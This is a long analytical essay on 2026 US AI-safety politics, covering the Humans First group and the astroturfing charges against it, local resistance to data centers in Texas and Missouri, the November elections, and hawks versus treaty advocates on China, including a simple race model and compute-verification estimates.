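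On 2 June Trump signed a weaker order, which asks companies to give the government 30 days to review their models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement". The order therefore cannot be used to create the system the signatories had asked for.

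Kremer nevertheless claimed the order as a win. Trump did sign an order after first backing away, and pressure from his supporters may have helped, though there is no direct evidence that it did. But policy moved away from the letter's demand, from a voluntary review of up to 90 days to one of 30.

Ten days later the administration did use compulsion, imposing export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had given it a preview and cooperated on reducing the risks. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The government had shown that it would restrict particular models, but these controls concerned their use abroad. The signatories had asked for a rule that every powerful model would have to satisfy before release, and the accord Trump reached with AI companies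 in September didn't contain one either.

### The charge of astroturfing

An interest group is astroturfing when it organises and pays for a campaign but presents it as a spontaneous grassroots movement. Jordan Schachtel made the fullest case against Humans First in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the essay in The Dossier that Sacks shared. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and its donors have funded much AI safety work. Schachtel argued that conservatives distrust effective altruists, so the movement needed "a vehicle that didn't look like it came from them". He thinks the real purpose is to control what AI systems may say.

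Schachtel called the effective altruists' policy agenda "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". The line is often misattributed to Sacks and taken as a description of Humans First. The distinction between the agenda and the group matters because CAIS could have such an agenda without Kremer sharing it.

The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, made a broader accusation in a report that the Washington Examiner summarised. It said effective altruists had hired a few Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover", and calculated that they had spent $5.9 billion in six years on political causes, grants and lobbying. That total covers a whole movement's spending, so it is very weak evidence about Humans First.

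In June the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, repeated the charge in Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*. The article cited a finding by Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a right-wing watchdog. The privacy policy on Humans First's website showed that the group used Action Network, a platform that markets itself as a tool for building progressive power. Berrien also pointed to the progressive organisers of the March launch, without mentioning that the group had since separated from its left wing. He treated "nonpartisan" as a retreat from "America First", but Humans First had adopted the "nonpartisan" label first.

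The table separates the facts behind these accusations from what critics inferred.

| Accusation | What the evidence supports | What critics inferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety staff created the group | Zhang and Agarwal of CAIS incorporated it | That they still direct it |
| Effective altruist money pays for it | CAIS lent it money; a foundation rooted in effective altruism had funded CAIS | That the foundation's money reached the group |
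| Progressives run it | They led one of its two wings until April, and it used a progressive platform | That they were still in charge in June |
| It recruited conservatives as cover | CAIS looked for someone to lead the conservative wing | That the recruits were dupes or insincere |
| It wants censorship | It wants testing and approval of powerful models | That officials would use this to control speech |

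The foundation is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. It gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not donated to CAIS for several years, that she did not know him, and that Humans First had taken no money from him. Even if all of this is true, earlier grants could have helped CAIS afford the loan. In August Kremer told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid it, but declined to give the amount. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had no obvious motive to invent an unpaid debt that embarrasses its own side.

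Kremer also said that Humans First had already separated from CAIS when she joined. That is hard to reconcile with Steinhauser's account that people from CAIS were looking for someone to do Kremer's job. The two organisations may have been legally separate by then, but CAIS evidently still had a say in who worked for Humans First.

She defended her own sincerity more convincingly. She said that she had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier, that she was "not for sale", and that stories of children manipulated by chatbots had drawn her to the issue. Allen likewise denied that anyone had "head-hunted and stooged" him, and he had published a book against transhumanism years before the group existed. CAIS also rejected the charge, writing that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, the better. The group's pledge named Anthropic, in which Moskovitz has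 invested, among the companies whose money politicians should refuse, which would be an odd choice for an organisation serving his interests.

The critics are therefore right about where Humans First came from, but their claims about what its members believe are mostly guesswork. In March its organisers told reporters who asked that CAIS had incubated it, so they weren't completely hiding its origins. The word "grassroots" is harder to defend, because although the group had conservative leaders and genuine supporters by April, CAIS staff had founded it only three months earlier and it was running at least partly on CAIS's money.

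### Complaints from progressives

Spitfire News's reporter liked the people at the New York meeting but distrusted the partnership with Trump's supporters. She argued that Democrats would have to help pass any federal AI law and that Republicans would then decide how to enforce it. Her example was the Florida bill, which would stop children from opening accounts with AI companions without a parent's permission. She thought enforcing it would probably require everyone to prove their age with identity documents. Nearly everyone at the meeting had raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them.

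That objection was about how Republicans would enforce a law, but other progressives distrusted the group's politics as a whole. Before its July protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, some people considering attending emailed the local organiser, worried that Humans First was closely aligned with conservative movements and also supported causes such as white nationalism, immigration raids and attacks on women's rights. They seem to have been judging the group by its associations, since its campaigns were about AI.

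Others on the left accepted the coalition. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation compared it to the French resistance, in which ideological enemies fought a common threat.

Kremer's past gave the AI industry a second way to attack Humans First. Nathan Leamer, who helps to run the advocacy arm of the industry's super PAC Leading the Future, compared her to the man who led the storming of the Bastille and said nobody was better at "storming buildings". Opponents could now present Humans First as a left-wing front to Trump's supporters and as a gang of extremists to business-minded conservatives, although the two descriptions contradict each other.

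### The protest in Kenilworth

In June Humans First announced a national day of protest against what it called the "unchecked expansion of AI data centers", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). People in many towns were already angry about data centers when Kremer took up the cause. On 18 July opponents held 142 protests in 42 states, which Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) describes as the first nationwide effort of its kind.

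A reporter from Transformer attended the protest in Kenilworth, where the company CoreWeave planned a data center. More than 30 people turned out in wildfire smoke and flooding rain. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the event, belonged to a group of residents who had already been opposing local data centers at council meetings. She learned that day from a journalist that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she said.

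Apart from Spaziani, none of the protesters who spoke to the reporter knew much about Humans First beyond its name. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Humans First had advertised the date on social media and invited local groups to sign up, rather than seeking out the protesters itself.

A consultant had claimed, apparently wrongly, that some of Humans First's protest photographs were AI-generated. The Kenilworth protest is good evidence that the group doesn't invent its crowds. But the number of protests is a poor measure of the group's own support, because the residents came to stop a building and not because of the group's views on testing frontier models. Knowing little about the group may also have helped the protesters work together, since its conservative ties had worried the progressives who emailed Spaziani beforehand.

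Attendance elsewhere is uncertain. If turnout in Kenilworth was typical, a little over 4,000 people protested nationally, but the weather there was terrible, so this estimate is unreliable. In *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, Steidler, a sceptic from the Lexington Institute think tank, wrote from a protest in West Virginia that the group was "at best" off to a slow start. Steidler also noted that there was no demonstration in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the country's highest concentration of data centers.

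### The bus tour and the October platform

In August Kremer revived a Tea Party method by announcing a national bus tour, the "Data Center Revolt". She argued that large technology companies were making communities pay for their infrastructure (Parks, 2026, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*). The tour left Texas on 12 September and crossed several states that mattered in the midterm elections. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, points out that Kremer sits on the Republican National Committee, the party's governing body, and that her tour created difficulties for Republican candidates caught between Trump and their voters.

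Kremer avoided confronting Trump over the "hoax" posts he published two days after the tour began. *Nonprofit Wants Guardrails and a 'Humans First' Approach to A.I* (Toldi, 2026) describes an interview in which she said she wanted the United States to win the AI race, but safely and with input from everyday Americans. In June she had said that her campaign was "really not about President Trump" but about lawmakers doing their jobs. This allowed her to keep her standing as a Trump supporter, but it also spared him criticism, although he had the most power to give her what she wanted.

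Local opponents of data centers hosted some of the stops, including one in Salix, Iowa (Hayworth 2026, *Salix, Iowa people who oppose data center to host national bus tour*). On 30 September the bus made its 29th stop, in Brigham City, Utah, near the site of Kevin O'Leary's proposed data center. Kylie Kremer, a senior adviser to the group, posed with a cardboard cutout of O'Leary. She then told KSL that Humans First was "not even anti-data center" and only wanted local people to have a say (*'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*).

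Many of the people she was trying to encourage wanted the project stopped. The chief executive of O'Leary's company replied that he agreed public sentiment mattered. He could accept the demand for consultation without giving up the data center, and consultation would not make the models running inside it safer. The group still asked for guardrails on AI itself, but at that stop it focused mostly on public involvement in planning.

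In October, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Many safety advocates also support export controls on AI chips, but the progressives who shared the stage in March would have been hard to persuade on visa restrictions.

The split may make lobbying harder once Democrats control Congress. Kremer has been lobbying lawmakers in person, but few Democrats will want to work with an organiser of the January 6 rally, and the progressive organisation that could have approached them was still unfinished in August. She remains better placed to appeal to Trump, who would have to sign any new law, but so far he has listened more to Sacks.

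## Opposition to data centers in conservative communities

People in many conservative towns were fighting the data centers used to train and run AI before Humans First arrived with its protests and bus tour. Raw Story reports that Amy Kremer got involved after hearing about protests over data center construction in 2024, and that the protesters' anger at elites reminded her of the Tea Party. If other opponents of data centers joined her in campaigning for tests of AI models, safety advocates would gain a large following in Republican areas. But Kremer is a career organiser, and most people who attend council meetings about data centers come to talk about their water or their electricity bills.

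### How many projects residents have contested

Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, has tracked this opposition since 2023. The table combines totals from its reports, including *Q1 2026*, with figures from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Opposition groups |
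|---|---|---|
| About two years to early 2025 | $64 billion | At least 142, in 24 states |
| April–June 2025 | $98 billion | Not given |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | 396 at the end of the year |
| January–March 2026 | $130 billion (at least 75 projects) | 833, in 49 states |

The dollar figures combine projects that residents blocked with projects they only delayed. The earliest report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, separated the two and found $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the proportions are still similar, developers may yet build most of what the later totals include. The free summary of the 2026 report also doesn't explain how the firm decides that local opposition, rather than something like a power shortage, caused a delay. The firm sells the project-level data that would help outsiders check.

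The growth itself is easier to believe because politicians have responded to it. In early 2026, legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums on data centers in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one.

The earliest report found that local concerns drove most of the opposition. Residents commonly complained about higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space.

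### Hood County and Hill County, Texas

Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, has 62,000 people. Its governing body, the elected commissioners court, is all Republican, according to Texas Scorecard. Developers have proposed eight data centers in the county, covering more than 7,600 acres. Greg Harrell, who chairs the county's Republican Party, told a town hall, "We love liberty and love a lack of regulation," and said data centers were taking advantage of that.

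The Texas Tribune (2026) traces the dispute to July 2025, when the county's top official asked the commissioners to support "Project Patriot". Nobody told them it was a data center. A city development official said she had signed a nondisclosure agreement and couldn't answer their questions, but they voted 3–1 to support the project.

That autumn Brian and Laura Crawford learned that a Florida company, Sailfish, wanted to build the 2,100-acre Comanche Circle project about 600 yards from their garden. Their neighbours' Facebook group soon became a nonprofit, Protect the Paluxy Valley. Many residents already lived with noise from a cryptocurrency mine and feared that the new project would drain the aquifer and strain the power grid. The local water board's minutes record a request for 150,000 gallons a day, but the developer says that figure was a mistake and that his three projects together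 would need less than 50,000.

In February 2026 Hood County commissioners Dave Eagle and Nannette Samuelson proposed a six-month moratorium on new industrial development. On the day of the vote Paul Bettencourt, a Republican state senator from Houston, asked the Texas attorney general to investigate any county that tried to impose one. The commission rejected the moratorium 3–2, and rejected it again two weeks later. Bettencourt said Texas couldn't allow "a crazy patchwork quilt" of local rules. The tech right makes the same argument in Washington against state AI laws. Republican governors had defended their states' powers against Congress in 2025, but here a Republican legislator was using the state's power against a local government run by his own party.

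The commissioners couldn't ban data centers, so they tried to regulate them. In March they unanimously cut the share of a site that a developer could build on from 50% to 10%. Matt Long, who helped write the rules, admitted that he wanted them to be strict "so none of them come". After a water utility refused to supply a project called Fort Spunky, the commissioners revoked their approval of it, and the developer sued. On 9 June they approved Comanche Circle 3–1, without conditions (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting*).

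Officials in Granbury, the county seat, may still lose their jobs. Residents petitioned to recall the mayor and four council members because the city had annexed the Project Patriot site. *Granbury residents sue to revive recall effort over data centers* (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026) reports that the city rejected the petitions and residents asked an appeals court to order an election. *Granbury recall election to proceed after city leaders' lawsuit dismissed* (Sentendrey and Freemon, 2026) reported on 3 December that the officials had also gone to court and lost, and that the recall would go ahead.

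On 12 May, commissioners in nearby Hill County took the risk that Hood County had refused and voted 3–2 for a one-year pause on data center construction outside city limits, apparently the first in Texas. Commissioner Jim Holcomb told The Texas Tribune that he hoped state leaders would see the vote as "a plea for help" rather than defiance. He also said he did not want to limit what people do with their own property.

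A developer sued within about two weeks, seeking $100 million. Its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) describes contracts to buy more than 800 acres at roughly $100,000 an acre. The pause therefore put about $80 million in payments to local landowners at risk, which helps explain why these votes divided people who otherwise agree about politics.

Supporters' claims about jobs deserve more suspicion. One lawsuit against Hood County said two proposed projects would create 60,000 jobs, almost one for every resident. The plan for another project shows 2,000 construction workers at the peak and 220 permanent staff. The promise of tax revenue is more plausible. One company told the commissioners it could add $5 billion to $20 billion to the county's tax base. But developers also asked commissioners to waive their property taxes, which would reduce the gain.

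### Festus, Missouri

An election changed little in Festus, a small city south of St. Louis in heavily Republican Jefferson County. The developer CRG Clayco wanted to build a $6 billion data center on 360 acres there. Greg Camp, the city administrator, called the revenue a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. Mayor Sam Richards dismissed the opponents as a vocal minority.

On 30 March 2026 the council voted 6–2 to approve an agreement for the project. Jefferson Review's *Voices Raised, Votes Cast* quotes a resident who said the dispute was about more than a data center, because city officials had "shut the residents out". Opponents had also obtained records in which officials called them "uneducated", according to KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026).

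Eight days later, all four council members on the ballot lost. None received more than 35% of the vote, according to Audacy's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight*. One of them, Brian Wehner, had supported earlier steps but voted against the agreement in March. The winners talked at least as much about openness as about the data center. The conservative site The Western Journal celebrated the result in *Missouri Incumbents Voted Out a Week After Ignoring Public Pressure*, which begins, "Democracy roared".

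The project survived, even though the newcomers and the one remaining member who had voted no in March seemed to have a majority of the eight seats. In June the council voted 4–3 against holding recall elections for the mayor and three other members (Carbery, *Festus City Council derails recalls*). In August a majority approved more land for the data center (Carbery, 2026, *Festus approves more data center-related annexations*). By late September the council had passed a budget that shows a surplus only if the project goes ahead (Carbery, *Rosy budget contingent on data center development*). Having planned its spending around the data center, the city has a strong reason to defend it, whoever sits on the council. The residents' remaining hope is a lawsuit, with a hearing due on 10 December.

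Voters in Independence, Missouri, also removed two of the five council members who had given a data center a 90% tax abatement, according to KBIA's *After these Independence councilmembers supported an AI data center, voters ousted them* (2026).

### The November 2026 elections

Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November, according to *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026). In Ohio, a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio backed restrictions in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

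News coverage attributed the results to concerns also raised in Hood County. In a Fox Business article, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) pointed to electricity costs and local control. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) emphasised utility costs and pollution, and noted that Black environmental organisers had been fighting the same battle for years.

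Democratic candidates benefited most from the issue. In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who wants to end the sales tax exemption for data centers, won a US Senate seat. In Georgia, anger over electricity bills had helped Democrats in 2025 win two of the five seats on the commission that regulates utilities. In November they won a third seat and took control.

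It's hard to say how many of these votes data centers changed. Ruddock warns that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters were also angry about the price of groceries and petrol. Before the election, *Data centers are driving some conservative Texas voters away from the GOP* (Arauz Peña, 2026) found only a handful of Hood County conservatives who planned to vote for Democrats or stay at home.

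Some conservatives saw the results as a national mistake. Eastman (2026), in *Voters Pull the Plug on Big Tech’s AI Data Center Boom*, suggested that China may have been the biggest winner of the night.

### Whether money would change residents' minds

In October Trump proposed that companies pay a "dividend" to communities that accept data centers. That month the energy news site Heatmap asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time cash payment they would want in exchange for a data center near their home. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that a majority would refuse any amount. Among those who named a price, the median was about $10,000. A developer in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, offered residents that amount, and they compared it to a bribe.

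It is easy to refuse a hypothetical payment, so the majority who would refuse a real one may be smaller. Even so, the result counts against the theory that residents only want a better deal. It is much weaker evidence of their views on AI, because the question was about a data center. Residents could refuse the money because of noise and still use a chatbot every day, while others who fear superintelligence could welcome the tax revenue. Republicans were evenly split on AI in NBC's poll early in 2026, so conservative hostility to data centers is poor evidence of hostility to the technology.

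### Whether local opposition helps AI safety

The simplest argument that local opposition helps AI safety advocates is that it limits computing power. Training advanced models requires enormous numbers of chips and the electricity to run them, so fewer data centers should slow progress, whatever the residents' motives. Delays would also help, since safety advocates mostly want more time.

Blocking individual projects looks less promising given how much power developers have requested. By May 2026 large projects in Texas had asked the state's main grid operator for 439 gigawatts, and data centers accounted for about 89% of the projects. Comanche Circle and its developer's two other projects might use 3 gigawatts, less than 1% of the total. Energy experts doubt that developers will build everything they have requested power for, so residents are probably blocking some projects that would never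 have been built.

Dangerous training also doesn't necessarily require a huge site. The Fort Spunky proposal was for 100 megawatts. By a rough estimate, that could run 70,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 operations, in about ten hours. A national shortage of data centers would slow the largest training runs, which use far more computing power, but it could not keep training runs below anything like MIRI's limit.

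Developers can also go elsewhere. CRG Clayco faced a year-long moratorium in St. Charles, Missouri, before the fight in Festus. In Texas, counties have little power to stop data centers outside city limits. Only 12% of the state's existing data centers are in those areas, but nearly half of the planned ones are. If towns across the United States resist, companies may run out of easy sites and could build abroad, where American safety laws would be harder to enforce.

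I find the argument about organisation stronger. Protect the Paluxy Valley grew out of a Facebook group, and within months its members were taking a bus to Austin to demand a statewide moratorium on data centers. Carbery reports in *Festus contingent joins Capitol data center protest* that about 15 people from Festus joined a similar rally at the Missouri Capitol in September. These residents have learned to pack a meeting and pressure a legislator, which most people who tell pollsters they worry about AI have never done.

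Safety advocates wouldn't have to change many of the opinions that data center opponents hold. Most adults already tell pollsters that they want independent safety standards for AI companies, so most of these opponents probably do too. Advocates mainly lack voters who care enough about AI to act on it, and data centers have made some people angry enough to remove a council. But that anger may not extend to the AI models that run in the data centers. At the Kenilworth protest in July, hardly anyone knew what Humans First stood for.

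The residents' demands are the biggest obstacle to an alliance. Hood County's new rules cover water, energy, drainage and building size, and a company could obey all of them while training any model it liked. Residents often don't know which company will use the site, so they can't single out companies that train the most advanced AI. One sign on the bus to Austin read "Support real intelligence not AI", but nobody in Hood County, Hill County or Festus was voting on how companies test their systems.

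Politicians have mostly connected data centers to the cost of living. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan as a Democrat, did so in his campaign, and Ruddock notes that many congressional candidates did the same. El-Sayed also wants federal regulation of the industry, so a connection to AI law is possible. But lower bills and an end to tax breaks would fulfill much of what these candidates promised, without any safety testing.

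Data center opponents would probably be more useful against preemption than in favour of a testing law. People in Hood County have watched a higher level of government tell their elected officials they had no power to act, and they would easily understand why a state objects when Congress does the same. Public Citizen's *Facing the Threat of Being Sued by the State* similarly argued on their behalf that if state lawmakers wouldn't help local communities, they should "at least get out of the way". The progressive group had also campaigned against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. A resident could agree with the group on both issues without having any view about superintelligence.

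## Disagreement over China

If American towns refuse data centers, companies may build them abroad. Likewise, if one country stopped training advanced AI, developers elsewhere, especially in China, could continue. Many safety advocates therefore think a lasting halt needs an agreement with Beijing. But many of their populist allies are China hawks, who see China as an adversary to contain and distrust agreements with it.

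### A race between two countries

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to build superintelligence or stop. A country that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gains 10, and the other country loses 10. If the winner loses control, both countries lose 100. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The table shows the average results when the chance of losing control is 10%. The numbers are illustrative.

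| | China stops | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | US 0, China 0 | US −19, China −1 |
| US builds | US −1, China −19 | US −10, China −10 |

The United States does slightly better by not building superintelligence if China stops, but much better by building it if China builds, because it faces the same danger either way and might at least win. China is in the same position. Both governments would prefer that nobody build it, but neither can safely stop based only on the other's promise. With these numbers, the United States should stop only if it is more than 90% sure that China has stopped, which would require inspections.

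How sure a government must be that its rival will also stop depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. If p is the chance of losing control, the government must be more than (1 − p)/(10p) sure. At a 20% chance, it must be more than 40% sure. Below about 9%, the formula gives more than 100%, so no inspections could make stopping worthwhile. At the 90% or more that MIRI's leaders expect, a government should stop even if it strongly suspects that its rival won't. But stopping alone would do it little good, since it would probably share in the disaster anyway. So even people who would accept a one-sided halt have reason to want an agreement.

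Verification is possible in principle because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count the chips and look for the buildings and power lines they need. But the strictest limits would be the hardest to check. About 700 chips, drawing roughly one megawatt, could reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in six weeks, and a cheating government could hide them in an ordinary factory. If the limit were 100 times higher, reaching it in six weeks would take a site as large as the proposed Fort Spunky data center. To make hiding chips harder, MIRI's draft would have governments gather AI chips into monitored sites, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

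### Treaty or quarantine

At the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, Bernie Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Steve Bannon spoke next and demanded that the United States "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party. Curi reports that Bannon wanted no chips, legal or smuggled, to reach China, and "no free ride off American technology". He turned to regulating AI at home only after making these demands.

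Bannon was hostile to Beijing long before he took an interest in AI. GZERO Media's *Steve Bannon's view of China* reports that, as White House chief strategist, he considered China's leadership the greatest existential danger to America. He now warns that AI is an existential danger too, but a treaty to contain it would mean trusting China's leadership.

His quarantine could substitute for verification. If China could not get the chips, Americans would not need to believe its promises, and the US government could restrain American companies without fear of losing to China. The plan is coherent as long as the quarantine works and the government then restrains the companies.

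However, a quarantine would slow China, not stop it. In May, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) reported that Chinese developers had closed the gap with American ones, often by "highly suspicious means". If the United States halted completely, even a slower China would eventually overtake it. Bannon's plan therefore supports a pause only while America leads, and safety advocates who want a lasting halt would still need Beijing's agreement.

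In January 2025 Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would ban trade in AI technology with China in both directions and stop American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. The trade ban would suit many safety advocates, but the research ban could hinder an AI treaty, because experts from both countries would have to work together on methods for monitoring chips and testing models. Congress could write an exception for such work, but Hawley's aim was to reduce contact.

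### Export controls on chips

Hawks and safety advocates agree most about keeping advanced chips out of China. In 2025, Jim Banks, a populist Republican senator from Indiana, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sponsored the GAIN AI Act. It would have required chip companies to offer their most advanced products to American buyers before selling them to China. Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill, while Nvidia and David Sacks opposed it.

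The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, which it passed by 77 to 20 in October 2025. The vote was on the whole bill, so it doesn't show how many senators cared about chips. In December, congressional negotiators left the measure, which the coalition against the AI industry wanted, out of the final text. They also left out the preemption of state AI laws, which the coalition opposed. The two decisions came within days of each other.

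That month Trump moved in the opposite direction, announcing that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that licensed chips were still not moving in mid-September 2026. In November, administration officials disagreed about how tightly to restrict China's access, according to *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit* (Scott, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports just before Trump met Xi that month. Hawks and safety advocates both had reason to welcome the tighter limits.

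Hawks and safety advocates want export controls for different purposes. Hawks want America to stay ahead. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, describes a congressional hearing in June where members of both parties supported keeping the lead over China. Safety advocates want to use the lead to allow time for caution, or to reduce the number of chips that inspectors would eventually have to count. The two groups can support the same export rule for years without settling this disagreement, but they would have to settle it once someone proposed that American companies slow down too.

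The controls could also make a treaty harder to verify. Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have argued that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. They had a commercial or political interest in saying so, but the argument has some merit. If the controls push China into building its own complete chip industry, foreign inspectors will know much less about how many chips it has. The controls help verification only if China's own production stays small or its government lets inspectors into the factories.

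A better basis for cooperation may be the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican and China hawk, introduced in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Cotton wanted to catch smugglers, but treaty inspectors would need much the same technology. Hawks could therefore help build part of a verification system without supporting a treaty, although China would probably reject a system run by the United States alone.

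### The talks with Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their first summit, in Beijing in May, produced no signed agreement on AI. After the second, in Washington in September, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what they would tell each other.

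The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's statement called it "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both statements. The difference matters little for a hotline, but a treaty to ban superintelligence would have to specify which technology it covers.

Before the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials were considering joint tests of advanced models, Scott reports. According to BigGo Finance, the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The US government also said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work. None of these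 agreements limits training or provides for inspections, so they give either country almost none of the confidence it would need to stop.

It isn't clear how Bannon and Hawley reacted to the dialogue or to Shenzhen. Both had already taken positions that conflict with parts of the talks. Bannon had demanded his quarantine ten days before the White House announced the dialogue, and joint testing would be very hard to reconcile with cutting off "every aspect" of AI. A hotline would be easier for a hawk to accept, since American presidents kept a direct line to Moscow during the Cold War without trusting the Soviet government.

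In the Senate, the parties reversed their expected roles. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) quotes Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praising the September summit as constructive but saying America must continue to lead in AI. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, accused Trump of "giving away the store to China". His complaint concerned trade and national security, and many in his party wanted Trump to go much further on AI.

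That same week, 17 senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on developing, testing and using advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) describes all 17 as Democrats and adds that they asked him to consider a mutual pause. Republican senators had joined Democrats on chip controls and domestic model testing, but none signed this letter.

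Supporting a treaty can also expose a politician to the damaging accusation that he is helping China. In May the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, suggested that Beijing was working through Sanders. Trump made a similar charge in September when he said that a conspiracy against AI was pleasing only China. A populist who backed a treaty would risk the same accusation from his own side, but one who called for export controls would not.

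### Whether hawks would help or block a treaty

The best argument for seeking hawks as allies is that voters and senators would believe them. An assurance that an agreement is verifiable carries more weight from someone who has distrusted Beijing for decades than from Sanders. Ronald Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles and allowed inspectors into each country's bases. The Senate approved it by 93 to 5. Jimmy Carter signed an arms treaty in 1979 that the Senate never voted on, partly because conservatives attacked it as too soft and partly because the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan.

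But Reagan was president and had decided he wanted the treaty, whereas Bannon holds no office and has argued for the opposite. Until he or another leading hawk says which inspections would be good enough, the argument from credibility depends on an ally safety advocates don't yet have. The Future of Life Institute gave Bannon a stage to argue for a quarantine. This did nothing to advance a treaty, though it probably did little harm, since he already had a large audience.

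A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one. Democrats will have fewer than 60 seats in the new Senate, so even if they all voted for a treaty, they would need at least eight Republicans to join them. Few Republican voters would press a senator to support one, given how widely they distrust China on AI.

China's jailing of pastors gives many religious conservatives another reason to distrust Beijing. IANS reports that a bipartisan group of senators, including the Republicans Ted Cruz and James Lankford, asked Trump to press Xi to release imprisoned pastors and members of religious minorities. They did not ask him to stop the talks, so their concern doesn't rule out a treaty. But a church leader who supported a treaty would have to defend an agreement with a government that jails pastors.

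Trump could avoid a Senate vote by signing an executive agreement, as presidents often do, and Bannon already prefers executive action on AI. But verification has to satisfy both sides, and China would want to know that America's halt would last beyond Trump's term. If half of America's politicians had promised to end it, China would have good reason to keep preparing to build. Support from hawks would therefore reassure China as well as Republican voters.

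Trump is probably more likely than Bannon to play the role Reagan did. Many Republicans follow his lead, and Daines's praise suggests that at least some of them will defend talks with Xi when Trump holds them. But Reagan believed nuclear war was a real danger, while Trump has called the danger from AI a hoax. In the two-country race, a leader who thinks the chance of losing control is near zero should build regardless of what the other side does.

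### Populists who reject the race

Some conservatives have attacked the idea that beating China justifies the sacrifices involved. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said the official reason for building AI quickly was to beat China and grow the economy. He objected that this asked Americans to give up everything else, including "a happier future for your children and grandchildren". Bannon told the same conference that he doubted Silicon Valley's loyalty to the United States and did not want its engineers deciding for Americans.

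In May 2026, Bannon and some 60 others wrote to Trump asking that the government approve powerful AI models before release. Such a requirement could slow American companies down whatever China did, so the signatories were in effect rejecting the race with China as an excuse to avoid regulation. According to Axios, the prevailing view in the White House was that America would win the race by keeping regulation light and overturning most state AI laws.

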